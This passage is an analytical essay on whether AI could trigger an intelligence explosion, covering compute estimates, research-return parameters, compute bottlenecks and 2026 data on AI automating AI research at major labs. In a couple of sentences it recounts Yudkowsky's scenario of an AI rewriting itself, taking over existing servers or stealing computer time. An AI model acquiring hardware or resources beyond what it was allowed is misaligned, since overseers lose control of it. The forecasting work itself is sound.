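With the standard harness, more reasoning mostly raises scores, although Astra does better with none than with a little. Maximum effort also costs about half as much as no reasoning, probably because the model wastes fewer moves when it reasons first. The figures therefore show that reasoning helps, but they can't show how much a larger budget would improve ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. In the Provider Adapter columns, Astra scores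 96.7% with reasoning switched off, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

### How much computing would match humanity's?

Yudkowsky also asks how much computing power an AI would need to outdo human researchers. He starts with an estimate he thinks is far too high. He counts seven billion people, each with about 100 billion neurons, and a thousand synapses (connections) per neuron, each firing around 100 times a second. That makes 10^16 operations a second for one brain and nearly 10^26 for everybody.

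He argues that very little of this goes to scientific problems. Most people aren't scientists, and most scientists don't work on the problems that would matter to a self-improving AI. Those who do need sleep, and they spend years at school learning what other people already know. They communicate by speech, so each listener has to work out the ideas again. Bureaucracies lose good ideas. Even a scientist concentrating hard can't use their whole brain on a problem, just as a brain that performs 10^16 operations a second is worse than a pocket calculator at multiplication. Yudkowsky concludes that civilization's effective computing power on the relevant problems may be "within easy range of what a moderately well-funded project could simply buy".

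The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, enough for half a million chips at roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling. Each chip can perform more than 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so the site can perform about 10^21. That is a hundred-thousandth of Yudkowsky's figure for humanity, or the equivalent of 100,000 brains. If 100,000 people do the AI research that matters and each works about a quarter of the hours in a week, the data centre can do four times as much computation as they do at work, before counting any other inefficiency.

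On that reckoning he was right about what a project could buy, but a data centre of this size costs tens of billions of dollars, which is more than "moderately well-funded" suggests. He gave no date or budget, so this doesn't prove him wrong. But the fastest supercomputer of 2013, China's Tianhe-2, performed about 3.4 × 10^16 operations a second, equal to between three and four brains by his count. For a machine like that to match the same 100,000 researchers, their remaining inefficiencies would have to waste all but one part in 7,000 of their brainpower during working hours. Yudkowsky might have accepted even that, since he suspected that the true figure for the thinking involved was "actually quite low".

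His figure for a single brain is also very uncertain. In another footnote he cites sources that put the average synapse anywhere from 0.003 to 10 activations a second, and he settles on about one. At that rate, a brain would perform 10^14 operations a second, a hundredth of his figure, and the data centre would match ten million brains.

Neither number shows how many researchers the data centre could replace, because that depends on what the algorithm achieves with each operation. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, so one copy writing 50 tokens a second performs about 4 × 10^13 operations a second, less than half of even the lower figure for a brain. It could write fluent prose but couldn't do a researcher's job. If a later model of the same size could, the data centre would have enough raw arithmetic for some 25 million copies. Yudkowsky makes the same point about algorithms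 against people who predict AI from Moore's law, and it applies equally to his own comparison with civilization.

Yudkowsky also expects Hanson to ask why AIs could spend all their time on AI research when people have to earn a living. He replies that dull work ties up a person's whole brain but would take only a small part of an AI's computing power. Hanson would then ask why other AIs wouldn't compete for the same work and drive down the pay. Yudkowsky's answer assumes that one AI is well ahead of the rest, or that it steals its computer time. Today's AI companies are closer to Hanson's picture, since they have several strong competitors and use many of their chips to serve the customers who help pay for them.

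### Gains without new chips or new training

There may also be a software overhang, meaning capability that better methods could quickly get from existing models and hardware. Neither the 2012 chapter nor the 2013 report appears to use the term. But Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI first rewrites its own software and takes over existing servers, depends on both kinds of overhang. So does Forethought's idea of a software intelligence explosion, which could be especially fast because no new factories would have to be built first.

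In 2022, Google researchers led by Jason Wei found a clear example when they gave the company's PaLM model school mathematics problems. It solved 17.9% of them, but the same model solved 56.9% when the prompt included a few examples that worked through the reasoning step by step. Nobody had put the ability there with that use in mind, and bringing it out took only a change to the prompt. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed many techniques for getting more out of trained models, including better prompts, access to tools and light additional training. They found that most improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost.

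The two ARC-AGI-3 scores look like an even more dramatic case. Astra's best score rises from 62.7% in the standard harness to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. On the games it solved in both harnesses, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beats Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrects its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which came from the same harness as Sol's score.

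But much of the gap reflects a handicap that the test imposed rather than unused ability. OpenAI built its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, and the standard harness prevents this so that ARC Prize can compare models from different companies on equal terms. The step-by-step prompts of 2022 are better evidence of an overhang, because people had been using language models for years without them.

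OpenAI's experience in July 2026 lies somewhere in between. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games when it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. When OpenAI switched on the same two features, retained reasoning and compressed histories, the scores tripled. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. The features already existed, so this was hardly a discovery, but for a while even OpenAI's own test results badly understated what the model could do.

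Gains like these are quick, but each can happen only once. Once Astra's harness preserves its reasoning, preserving it again adds nothing, and a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement on that test. A company can likewise fill its spare chips with copies only once. A large overhang could therefore make the start of an intelligence explosion abrupt even if r is below 1 and progress slows afterwards. With r above 1 and no overhang, the explosion would begin at whatever pace human researchers had already reached.

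## How fast research effort turns into better software

Whether r is above or below 1 depends on how much better software gets each time the effort behind it doubles. Neither the 2012 chapter nor the 2013 report estimates this, but both discuss it. One of the things Muehlhauser and Salamon say might delay human-level AI is that researchers may use up the easy discoveries, as they seem to have done in some other sciences. They don't ask whether this would also slow down machines that took over the research, though the easy discoveries would be gone for machines too.

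Yudkowsky is more worried that "human science scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists". An extra decade seems to help a field far more than extra scientists do.

### Why extra scientists add so little

Yudkowsky's impression was that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had vastly more scientists. One possible explanation is that problems get harder at about the rate that fields hire people. He finds this plausible for Intel, which plans years ahead and could hire just enough engineers to keep up its usual pace. He doubts that whole sciences would match their hiring to the difficulty of their problems, since they take whatever funding they can get. Another possible explanation is that discoveries have to build on one another, so extra people have little to do until somebody finishes the current step.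 He concedes that if either explanation is right, an AI that spread onto more hardware would scale little better than people do.

But Yudkowsky mostly blames institutions. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new theory is accepted only when its opponents die. Yudkowsky adds a "hero theory", in which any organization has room for one to five people who are allowed to be important, and everybody else senses this and stops trying. That would explain why a startup of ten people often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. Universities may also produce PhDs and papers without knowing how to train scientists. He admits that the sociology of science isn't his field, but he thinks that none of these problems need affect a single AI running on more hardware.

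He also thinks that people waste much of their effort on communication, and again cites Kasparov's game against the World. He estimates that the voters on a typical move had about 10^18 synapses in total, compared with Kasparov's 10^14, yet they lost. The voters had to communicate in words, so one who had analysed a position couldn't copy that understanding into a hundred other heads, have each explore a variation, and then merge the results. Besides its other weaknesses as evidence, the game differs from research in that research groups don't settle questions by majority vote.

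In the economists' equation, harder problems mean a higher β and wasteful institutions a lower λ. At best, we can estimate the ratio r = λ/β for human researchers from historical data, and machines would face the same problems but not necessarily the same bureaucracy. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that people manage a λ of 0.3, so that r is 0.6 and progress would fade. If well-coordinated machines could raise λ to 0.6, r would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. But λ could also be lower for machines than for people, because a thousand copies of one model may well produce the same ideas and miss the same things, and so duplicate more work than a thousand people would.

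### Rising effort and steady progress

Yudkowsky had only an outsider's impression of most sciences, but economists have since measured something close to what he described. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several fields with the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Research effort in the United States had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing no faster than before. In their best-known case, Moore's law, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

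Thorstad uses these findings in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that if good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field economists have examined, we should expect the same in AI, and machines that improve themselves will find each improvement harder than the last. He adds that progress may stall on whichever part of the process is slowest to improve. So anyone who predicts accelerating growth over many generations of machines needs to explain why AI would be an exception.

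Thorstad's premise is well supported, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a program becomes four times as efficient while the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace doubles, so productivity per researcher halves. If copies of the program were the researchers, there would be four times as many of them, and only twice as many would be needed. Progress would speed up, because r is 2. Falling productivity per researcher shows only that β is above zero, and an explosion is still possible if λ is larger than β.

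Moore's law illustrates this. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. Chip progress didn't explode because people had to design the chips, and the number of engineers grew only as fast as companies hired them. For the American economy as a whole, the figures of Bloom and his colleagues imply an r of about a third. Productivity per researcher fell steeply in both cases, so such a fall doesn't show whether r for AI research is above or below 1, and researchers have to estimate r for software directly.

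### The estimates

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to do this for several kinds of software. Their most detailed case is Stockfish, a free, constantly updated chess program. They measured how much less computation later versions needed to play as well as earlier ones between 2013 and 2024. The simplest way to get r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, but this can mislead when λ is small. It also doesn't account for luck or for uneven progress, which is common in software. Stockfish, for example, improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues therefore added random fluctuations and sudden jumps to the economists' equation and looked for the values of λ and β that made the observed history most likely.

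For Stockfish they found an r of 0.83, which means that doubling the effort makes the program about 1.8 times as efficient. Its returns seem to diminish slightly too fast for an explosion, though it is only one program and the margin of error extends above 1. This counts somewhat against the view that institutions are to blame for diminishing returns, because Stockfish's development doesn't depend on journals or elderly professors. Its developers decide whether to keep a change by having the old and new versions play thousands of games.

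In 2025, Forethought published two analyses of AI itself. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, weighs the feedback from machine researchers against diminishing returns, and its estimates of r run from 1 to 4. In the second analysis, Davidson and Thomas Houlden settled on 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and combined it with guesses about the initial speed-up and the limits of software. They put the chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of compressing more than ten years that much at about 20%. These are judgements about what would happen once machines do all the research.

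The same year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got a higher figure, 1.89, for language models. Two estimates from autumn 2026 are close to 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put r at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled each year while staff and computing power have also roughly tripled. They call their calibration very rough.

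Most earlier work measured how much computation it takes to train a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures how much it takes to run one, which is useful because the number of machine researchers a company can employ depends on it. The computation needed to reach a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions has been falling about 3.2-fold a year. That figure comes from a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli averages it with estimates based on training and gets 2.5-fold. Staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

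| Estimate | Software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer vision | | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | reinforcement learning | | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | solvers for logic puzzles | | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | linear programming | | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | | 1–4 |
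| Davidson and Houlden | mainly computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI algorithms | 1 | |
| Tadepalli | running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1. Several rest on the same few data sets, so their average shouldn't be treated as more precise than the individual estimates. Together, the ranges make a very low r for AI software, like the one-third for the whole economy, look unlikely, but they also make it hard to be confident of an explosion.

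### Why the ranges are so wide

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives very different results with other published figures for algorithmic progress. They use a threefold improvement each year, but the estimates they cite range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a modern system. If research inputs triple every year, the lowest estimate gives an r of 0.37, which would mean a clear fizzle, and the highest gives 2.1, which would mean a clear explosion. The difference comes entirely from how people measure progress.

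Research effort is no easier to measure. For a chess program, one could count the people working on the best engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrower group usually starts smaller and grows faster, which makes r look lower. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because the price depended on generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and much else, and they couldn't work out whose research to count.

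If research effort and software each grow by a constant percentage every year, even perfect measurements can't determine λ and β, because any values with the right ratio fit the data. The data also fit the theory that software improves at its own pace regardless of spending. Erdil and colleagues suggest a basic test for any measure of effort, which is whether it predicts progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect. Often none of the available measures passes. They fail because effort has hardly ever risen or fallen sharply enough, for long enough, to show its effect, so the failures aren't evidence that research is useless.

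An experiment could supply the variation that the historical data lack. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

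Even an exact value of r for the past could be wrong for the future, because r averages over many kinds of improvement and machines will be better at some kinds than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation. If machines cut the computation for one of them by a factor of a thousand but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort, where progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever machines are bad at. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double in speed.

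### Experiments need computers too

A more serious problem with the estimates than their imprecision is that staff and computing power have grown together at the leading AI companies, so progress that looks like the work of researchers may owe much to the experiments they had the computing power to run. The estimate of r is about the same whichever one is counted, because the two have grown at similar rates. But the distinction matters a great deal once machines take over the research, because better software lets a company run more machine researchers on the same chips without providing more chips for testing their ideas.

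How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computation, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is 2, a company will use about 20% more computation per researcher when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computation. If it is 0, the ratio stays the same, just as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car whatever drivers and cars cost. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

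The table shows how total research effort changes when the number of researchers grows and computing power stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Researchers | Effort, elasticity 0.5 | Effort, elasticity 1 | Effort, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the research effort. An intelligence explosion would then stop for lack of experiments, however high r had been in the past, unless ideas became easier to find as software improved. If the elasticity is 1, an explosion is possible, but r has to be higher than the usual threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If that share reflects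 how much labour contributes, r would have to exceed 3, which is above every central value in the table of estimates. The usual threshold applies only if the elasticity is above 1.

People who know AI research well disagree about which case is realistic. Additional researchers could save computation by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones and running them at a small scale first. But they would eventually have to test their ideas on large models. A company that could run only small experiments might have underrated the transformer, for example.

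Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. They then looked at how computation per employee changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages.

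They did this under two different assumptions. In the first, researchers need computation, measured in arithmetic operations. In the second, researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading AI models, so a company whose research computers stay the same can run fewer experiments each time those models grow. The first assumption gives an elasticity of 2.58 and the second gives −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

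The two models give opposite answers because they measure the price of computing differently. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing and a shrinking share on wages. An arithmetic operation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time. If operations are what matter, the companies bought so many more of them that computing's share of spending rose even as its relative price fell, which is what one expects if computing can substitute for researchers. But an experiment at the scale of the leading models became far more expensive, because the models had grown so much. If those experiments are what matter, the companies spent a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising fastest, which is what one expects if researchers can't easily replace it.

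Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different parts of the data and with a different way of calculating the price of computation.

| Data | Elasticity, counting operations | Elasticity, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

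They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. This overstates the similarity for the first model, because 0.89 is below 1 and would imply complements even in that model, although the margin of error includes 1. So changing how one calculates the price of chips can remove the evidence for an explosion.

The data are weakest on how much computing companies used for research. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and that nearly all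 the rest went into experiments. The exact ratio matters only if it changed over time, and nobody has shown that it stayed constant.

Neither result should therefore change anyone's mind much. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive. The results do show that the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of a leading model, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage of this kind only postpones the shortage of computing power. To escape it, machines would have to keep getting better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones.

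### More researchers or better ones

Machine researchers might lack ability even if they could run all the experiments they wanted. The usual equation treats researchers' ability as interchangeable with their number. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

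Tadepalli replaces the single quantity of research effort with a long list of tasks, some of which only people can do. Making the machines more efficient helps for a while, but eventually the tasks that only people can do limit progress. Teaching the machines more tasks without making them more efficient isn't enough either, because the same chips are spread over more work. An explosion requires the machines to improve fast enough in both respects, and faster improvement in one can't make up for slow improvement in the other.

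The returns on efficiency are the r of 1.07 in the table of estimates. To estimate the returns on capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the longest tasks that models can complete about half the time. He assumes that longer tasks are harder and that the share of research made up of very long tasks falls predictably as their length increases. Under these assumptions, each time the length of task that models can complete doubles, they can take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this progress that came from larger training runs, he puts the returns on capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Here, too, a value above 1 is enough.

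Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck, and it was the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for his inputs. How much the result depends on one input, the rate of efficiency progress, is more informative. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. His model counts only the computation that runs the machine researchers, so any shortage of computation for their experiments would make an explosion less likely than these figures suggest.

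## When machines do part of the research

In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the overall pace. Following Hanson, Muehlhauser and Salamon similarly argue in note 21 of the 2012 chapter that the tasks left to people hold back overall progress until machines can do nearly all of them. Machines could then take over half of AI research with only a modest effect, and the dramatic effect would come near full automation. In the 2013 report, by contrast, Yudkowsky thought that a system working on itself would either stall or take off, with little in between. By 2026, machines were doing enough AI research to allow some test of both predictions.

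### The last few per cent

Suppose that machines take over a share f of a research project, measured by the time the work used to take, and do it a hundred times as fast as people. People do the rest at their old speed. The project now takes (1 − f) + f/100 of its former time, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/100)

| Share that machines do | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 |
| 51% | 2.02 |
| 98% | 33.6 |
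| 99% | 50.3 |
| 100% | 100 |

Raising the machines' share of the work from 50% to 51% makes the project 2% faster, while raising it from 98% to 99% makes it 50% faster, because that halves the work left to people. Automating the last 1% doubles the speed. Machines that did half the work could at most double the speed, even if they were infinitely fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel.

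The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks. If researchers rearrange the work, for example by running ten automated experiments in place of one that somebody designed with care, the speed-up can be larger than the formula predicts. Machines can also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. This raises their share of the activity without saving anyone time, so the measured share can be much higher than f. f also has to be a share of everything that takes time, including waiting for a training run to finish.

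Building AI involves many tasks. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* describes data scientists who work out the theory, coders who put it into practice, engineers who scale up small models, people who find or generate training data, and safety teams who check the result. According to the article, some of these jobs will probably be harder to automate than others.

### Bottleneck or breakthrough

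In the argument from evolution, a mind too weak to improve itself makes no progress without help, while one that can improve itself does so faster and faster. Yudkowsky calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough". Minds in the border region between the two seem to improve themselves slowly, steadily and significantly. He writes that this region "need not be wide", and that any mind inside it would be moving towards takeoff.

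A border that is narrow in terms of ability can still take a long time to cross. Suppose a machine needs four years to double its ability for the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first three doublings take seven years, and the infinitely many that remain all fit into the eighth. Yudkowsky answers in a footnote that some AIs might need centuries to reach superintelligence by their own efforts, but that they would be irrelevant because a faster project that started later would overtake them.

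The two predictions also differ in that the chapter's note is about people and machines working together, while Yudkowsky describes what a machine does "without outside help".

### How little might be enough to start

In Section 3.10 of the report, Yudkowsky asks how capable a machine must be to set off an intelligence explosion, and compares two processes that haven't done so. Natural selection produced the human brain without planning, but only after between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms, by one estimate. Human engineers are far more intelligent, but had tried far fewer designs in sixty years of work on AI. Yudkowsky sees many possibilities between these two. A machine might be less intelligent than a computer scientist but try many more ideas, or search fewer designs than evolution but search them better. It could also use each discovery immediately to improve its search, whereas evolution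 never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation.

Yudkowsky then looks for lower and upper bounds on the ability a machine needs to keep improving itself. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be too weak. Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler, but running it again changes little. The upper bound is a machine with von Neumann's ability that works faster than any human team and on more things at once. If that machine couldn't build a better one, people couldn't either. His median guess is well above the compiler and significantly below the fast von Neumann.

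Researchers keep moving into this unexplored territory with new algorithms and bigger computers. Since none of these had set off an explosion, Yudkowsky argues that the next one probably won't, but that the chance that at least one will over several decades is much higher. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which in its simplest form gives the next attempt a 1 in 12 chance of success after ten failures. By the same rule, the chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts is 48%.

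He also describes a less explosive possibility. Mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice, and AI might be similar. In that case, no affordable amount of computing would let a machine build better AI than people can until it could do computer science at their level, and people would have to keep improving it themselves until then. This possibility takes up one paragraph of the report, but it turned out to be closer to what happened than the main scenario.

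### What the companies count

The figure people quote most often is the share of Anthropic's new code written by Claude, its AI model. According to Mint, that share was more than four-fifths in May 2026. It was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how staff went from pasting a chatbot's snippets into a text editor to using agents that write and edit whole files.

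If AI research consisted only of writing code and Claude wrote 80% of it, research would be 4.8 times as fast by the formula. But Anthropic says that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the part each engineer wrote without it was still 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Even if Claude wrote 90%, the human part would be only a fifth smaller than in 2024. So most of Claude's code is extra. Some of it is surely valuable, but we can't tell from Claude's share how much of the old work people no longer do.

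Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, is a better attempt. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that people supervise only the general direction of this work, and that its share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. With a share of 26%, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.35. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is another reason for caution.

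Choosing what to try next is one of the research tasks that people were expected to keep. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with Claude's. In April 2026, a model called Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. Good choices at single points in a project don't add up to a good research programme, but this is some evidence that such judgement is within machines' reach.

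OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. But Help Net Security reported from OpenAI's data that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that ran for four to eight hours. An intervention might be a one-line correction or a rescue of a failing task, and the two would affect f very differently.

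OpenAI's researchers were using the system. A chart from OpenAI's report, discussed by Simon Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Such spending shows that researchers, or their managers, think the agents are worth paying for, but it measures only what goes into research.

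### More activity than results

Researchers outside the companies have tried to measure what AI adds to the final product, and they generally find less. In the best-known experiment, which METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

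METR began a follow-up later that year with newer tools. Developers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR suspected that the true gains were larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and kept the tasks where it helped most out of the experiment. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, which have improved a great deal since, so it is not a finding about current systems.

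The gap between how much developers think AI speeds them up and the measured effect may be more durable. The developers in the first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. In 2026, technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's own engineers estimated theirs at about 4 times. If those engineers overestimated by the same factor as the open-source developers in the trial, their actual gain would be about 2.7 times.

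Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters produced much more code, but only for a while. Their code also became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checkers, and these problems lasted and slowed later work. In 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar gap between activity and results. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Numbers like these would result if writing code were a little over a third of the work of producing a release and the rest went no faster.

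That pattern is what one would expect from the chapter's note. But it comes from ordinary software, and AI research may be different. A machine can measure whether a training method lowers a model's error, so it can check many of its own ideas without waiting for customers.

METR studied one such case, a contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. From interviews with two of the main contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a version that people had already optimized heavily and let them spend up to $10,000, which would pay for about four percentage points of improvement at the human rate. The models made only small contributions.

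In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. A new agent may make a burst of discoveries that soon ends, so one can't extrapolate from its first month. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes much the same observation but finds it more impressive. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where machines have become very good at picking a large amount of low-hanging fruit through persistence. They disagree partly about how much low-hanging fruit there is, and better agents can also make discoveries that earlier ones couldn't.

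Agents do worst where nobody has defined the task for them. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that by mid-2026 the work left to people was mostly deciding what would count as an answer. Lines of code are a poor measure of that work.

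### Has AI progress sped up?

If machines were making AI research much faster, AI progress should eventually speed up too. Anthropic looked for this in September 2026 and found no sustained twofold acceleration. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, says the company has acknowledged that its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, and concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. The pace may have doubled even if there is no proof that the doubling will last. The formula also gives a factor of two when machines do half the work, which is too small a speedup to call an explosion.

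Whether AI progress has sped up depends on the index used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests of AI models into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version with a different set of tests. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index, while on Anthropic's version it appeared to represent six months of progress in two. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks. If so, it would measure progress in machines' ability to do AI research better than Epoch's index does, but progress in other abilities less well.

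Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. In their model, the feedback loop runs only through the narrow abilities, so coding and optimization could accelerate while other skills improved no faster than before, perhaps for lack of suitable training data. An intelligence explosion in the sense of both the 2012 and 2013 texts would need the broad abilities to accelerate too.

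METR staff later examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration that began in late 2025, and they guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Noahpinion quotes these findings in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* and notes that they rest on private data and on Anthropic's version of the index. thezvi complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people shouldn't have needed three METR staff to believe what the companies had been saying about themselves. But companies and their engineers have reasons to overrate their own tools, so an outside team with access to the data provides much better evidence, even when its central number is a guess.

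The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace had doubled and AI were responsible for 80% of that increase, AI would account for 40% of current progress, and people and extra hardware for the other 60%.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A twofold or even fourfold speed-up can come from a tool that only makes researchers more productive. Whether AI progress can keep accelerating on its own depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster while the number of researchers, the chips and every other outside input stay fixed.

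They estimate the loop in three steps. A lasting 1% rise in research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, since they put r at roughly 1. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score, so a 1% improvement adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by another 1%, or about 15% per full point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic's progress would be self-sustaining if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

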